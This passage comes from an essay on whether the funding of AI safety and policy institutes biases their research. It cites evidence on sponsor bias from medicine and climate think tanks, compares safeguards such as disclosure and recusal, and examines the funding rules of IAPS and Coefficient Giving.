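Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines describing AI as a threat to human survival became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern.

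This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It doesn't show whether one issue takes time or money from the other when a Senate aide has two hours for AI that week or a foundation has a fixed budget. Whether the money displaces anything depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with it. Moskovitz and Tuna might have spent more on malaria, and they seem unlikely to have funded research on workplace surveillance. The critics have a stronger case about aides' time, because an hour spent in a briefing on biological weapons could have been spent on software used in hiring.

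### Does funding change findings?

The best evidence on how sponsors affect research comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared drug and medical device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 percent more likely to have favourable results and 34 percent more likely to have favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference.

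Policy papers are more open to this kind of bias than drug trials, because their authors can choose which costs to count and which options to compare. But most foundations don't sell the product under study. The medical findings apply more closely to OpenAI's grants than to Coefficient's, though a foundation with billions in Anthropic shares falls somewhere in between.

Think tanks are harder to study. In 2016 the sociologist Justin Farrell analysed 20 years of writing by 164 organisations, many of them think tanks, that opposed the scientific consensus on climate change or action to address it. Those with corporate funding were more likely to publish polarising material, and their themes differed from those of the others. Farrell's results don't show whether companies changed what the organisations wrote or paid organisations that were already writing what they liked.

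A researcher could separate them only if a funder appeared or vanished for reasons unrelated to anyone's findings, as FTX did when it went bankrupt in November 2022. A study could compare what FTX's grantees published before and after the bankruptcy with the output of similar institutes that never had its money. If the former grantees' views shifted towards those of their new funders while the other institutes' views did not, that would suggest influence. There are so few institutes, though, that only a large shift could be distinguished from chance.

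### What the safeguards cover

Institutes and funders use several rules to protect their independence, and each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing company money | A company commissioning work or threatening to stop paying | Gifts from people who own the company's shares |
| Disclosing funders | Readers trusting a report without knowing who paid | Any influence the funder has; unnamed donors behind pooled funds |
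| Recusal | A grantmaker deciding on a friend's application | The interests of the donor and of colleagues who know the applicant |
| Several funders | One funder being able to close the institute | Funders whose wealth depends on the same shares |

IAPS has one of the clearest rules on funding. It refuses company money and any other funding that it believes might compromise its independence. In the spring of 2026 it said that all its money came from nonprofit funders and individual donors, which would exclude governments too. The ban on company money rules out contracts like the one Epoch signed with OpenAI. But IAPS judges for itself whether its other funders threaten its independence, and it would find it very hard to conclude that the one providing more than half its budget did.

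Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to list relevant relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient's lawyers then recommend how to handle any conflict, such as by telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or taking the person off the grant. The policy generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, and bans them from trading shares in companies on a restricted list. It covers employees who own Anthropic shares, but not donors whose stake in the company may be worth $12 billion.

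Disclosure would partly close this gap and take little effort. Coefficient could publish each year what share of its AI grants came from donors with large holdings in AI companies, and institutes could repeat the figure in reports that assess those companies. Readers would still have to decide how much this funding mattered, as they did after Epoch's late disclosure, but they could do so before relying on the work.

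Having several funders best protects an institute against losing one of them, but it is difficult to arrange. If IAPS let no funder supply more than a quarter of its $10 million budget, it would need at least four that could each give $2.5 million a year. A grant of that size to IAPS, one institute among dozens, would have been 7 percent of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI safety in 2025. The growth expected at Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation makes such a rule more realistic in 2026. The rule would protect IAPS less if all four funders depended on AI shares, because one bad year for the industry could force them all to cut their grants at the same time.
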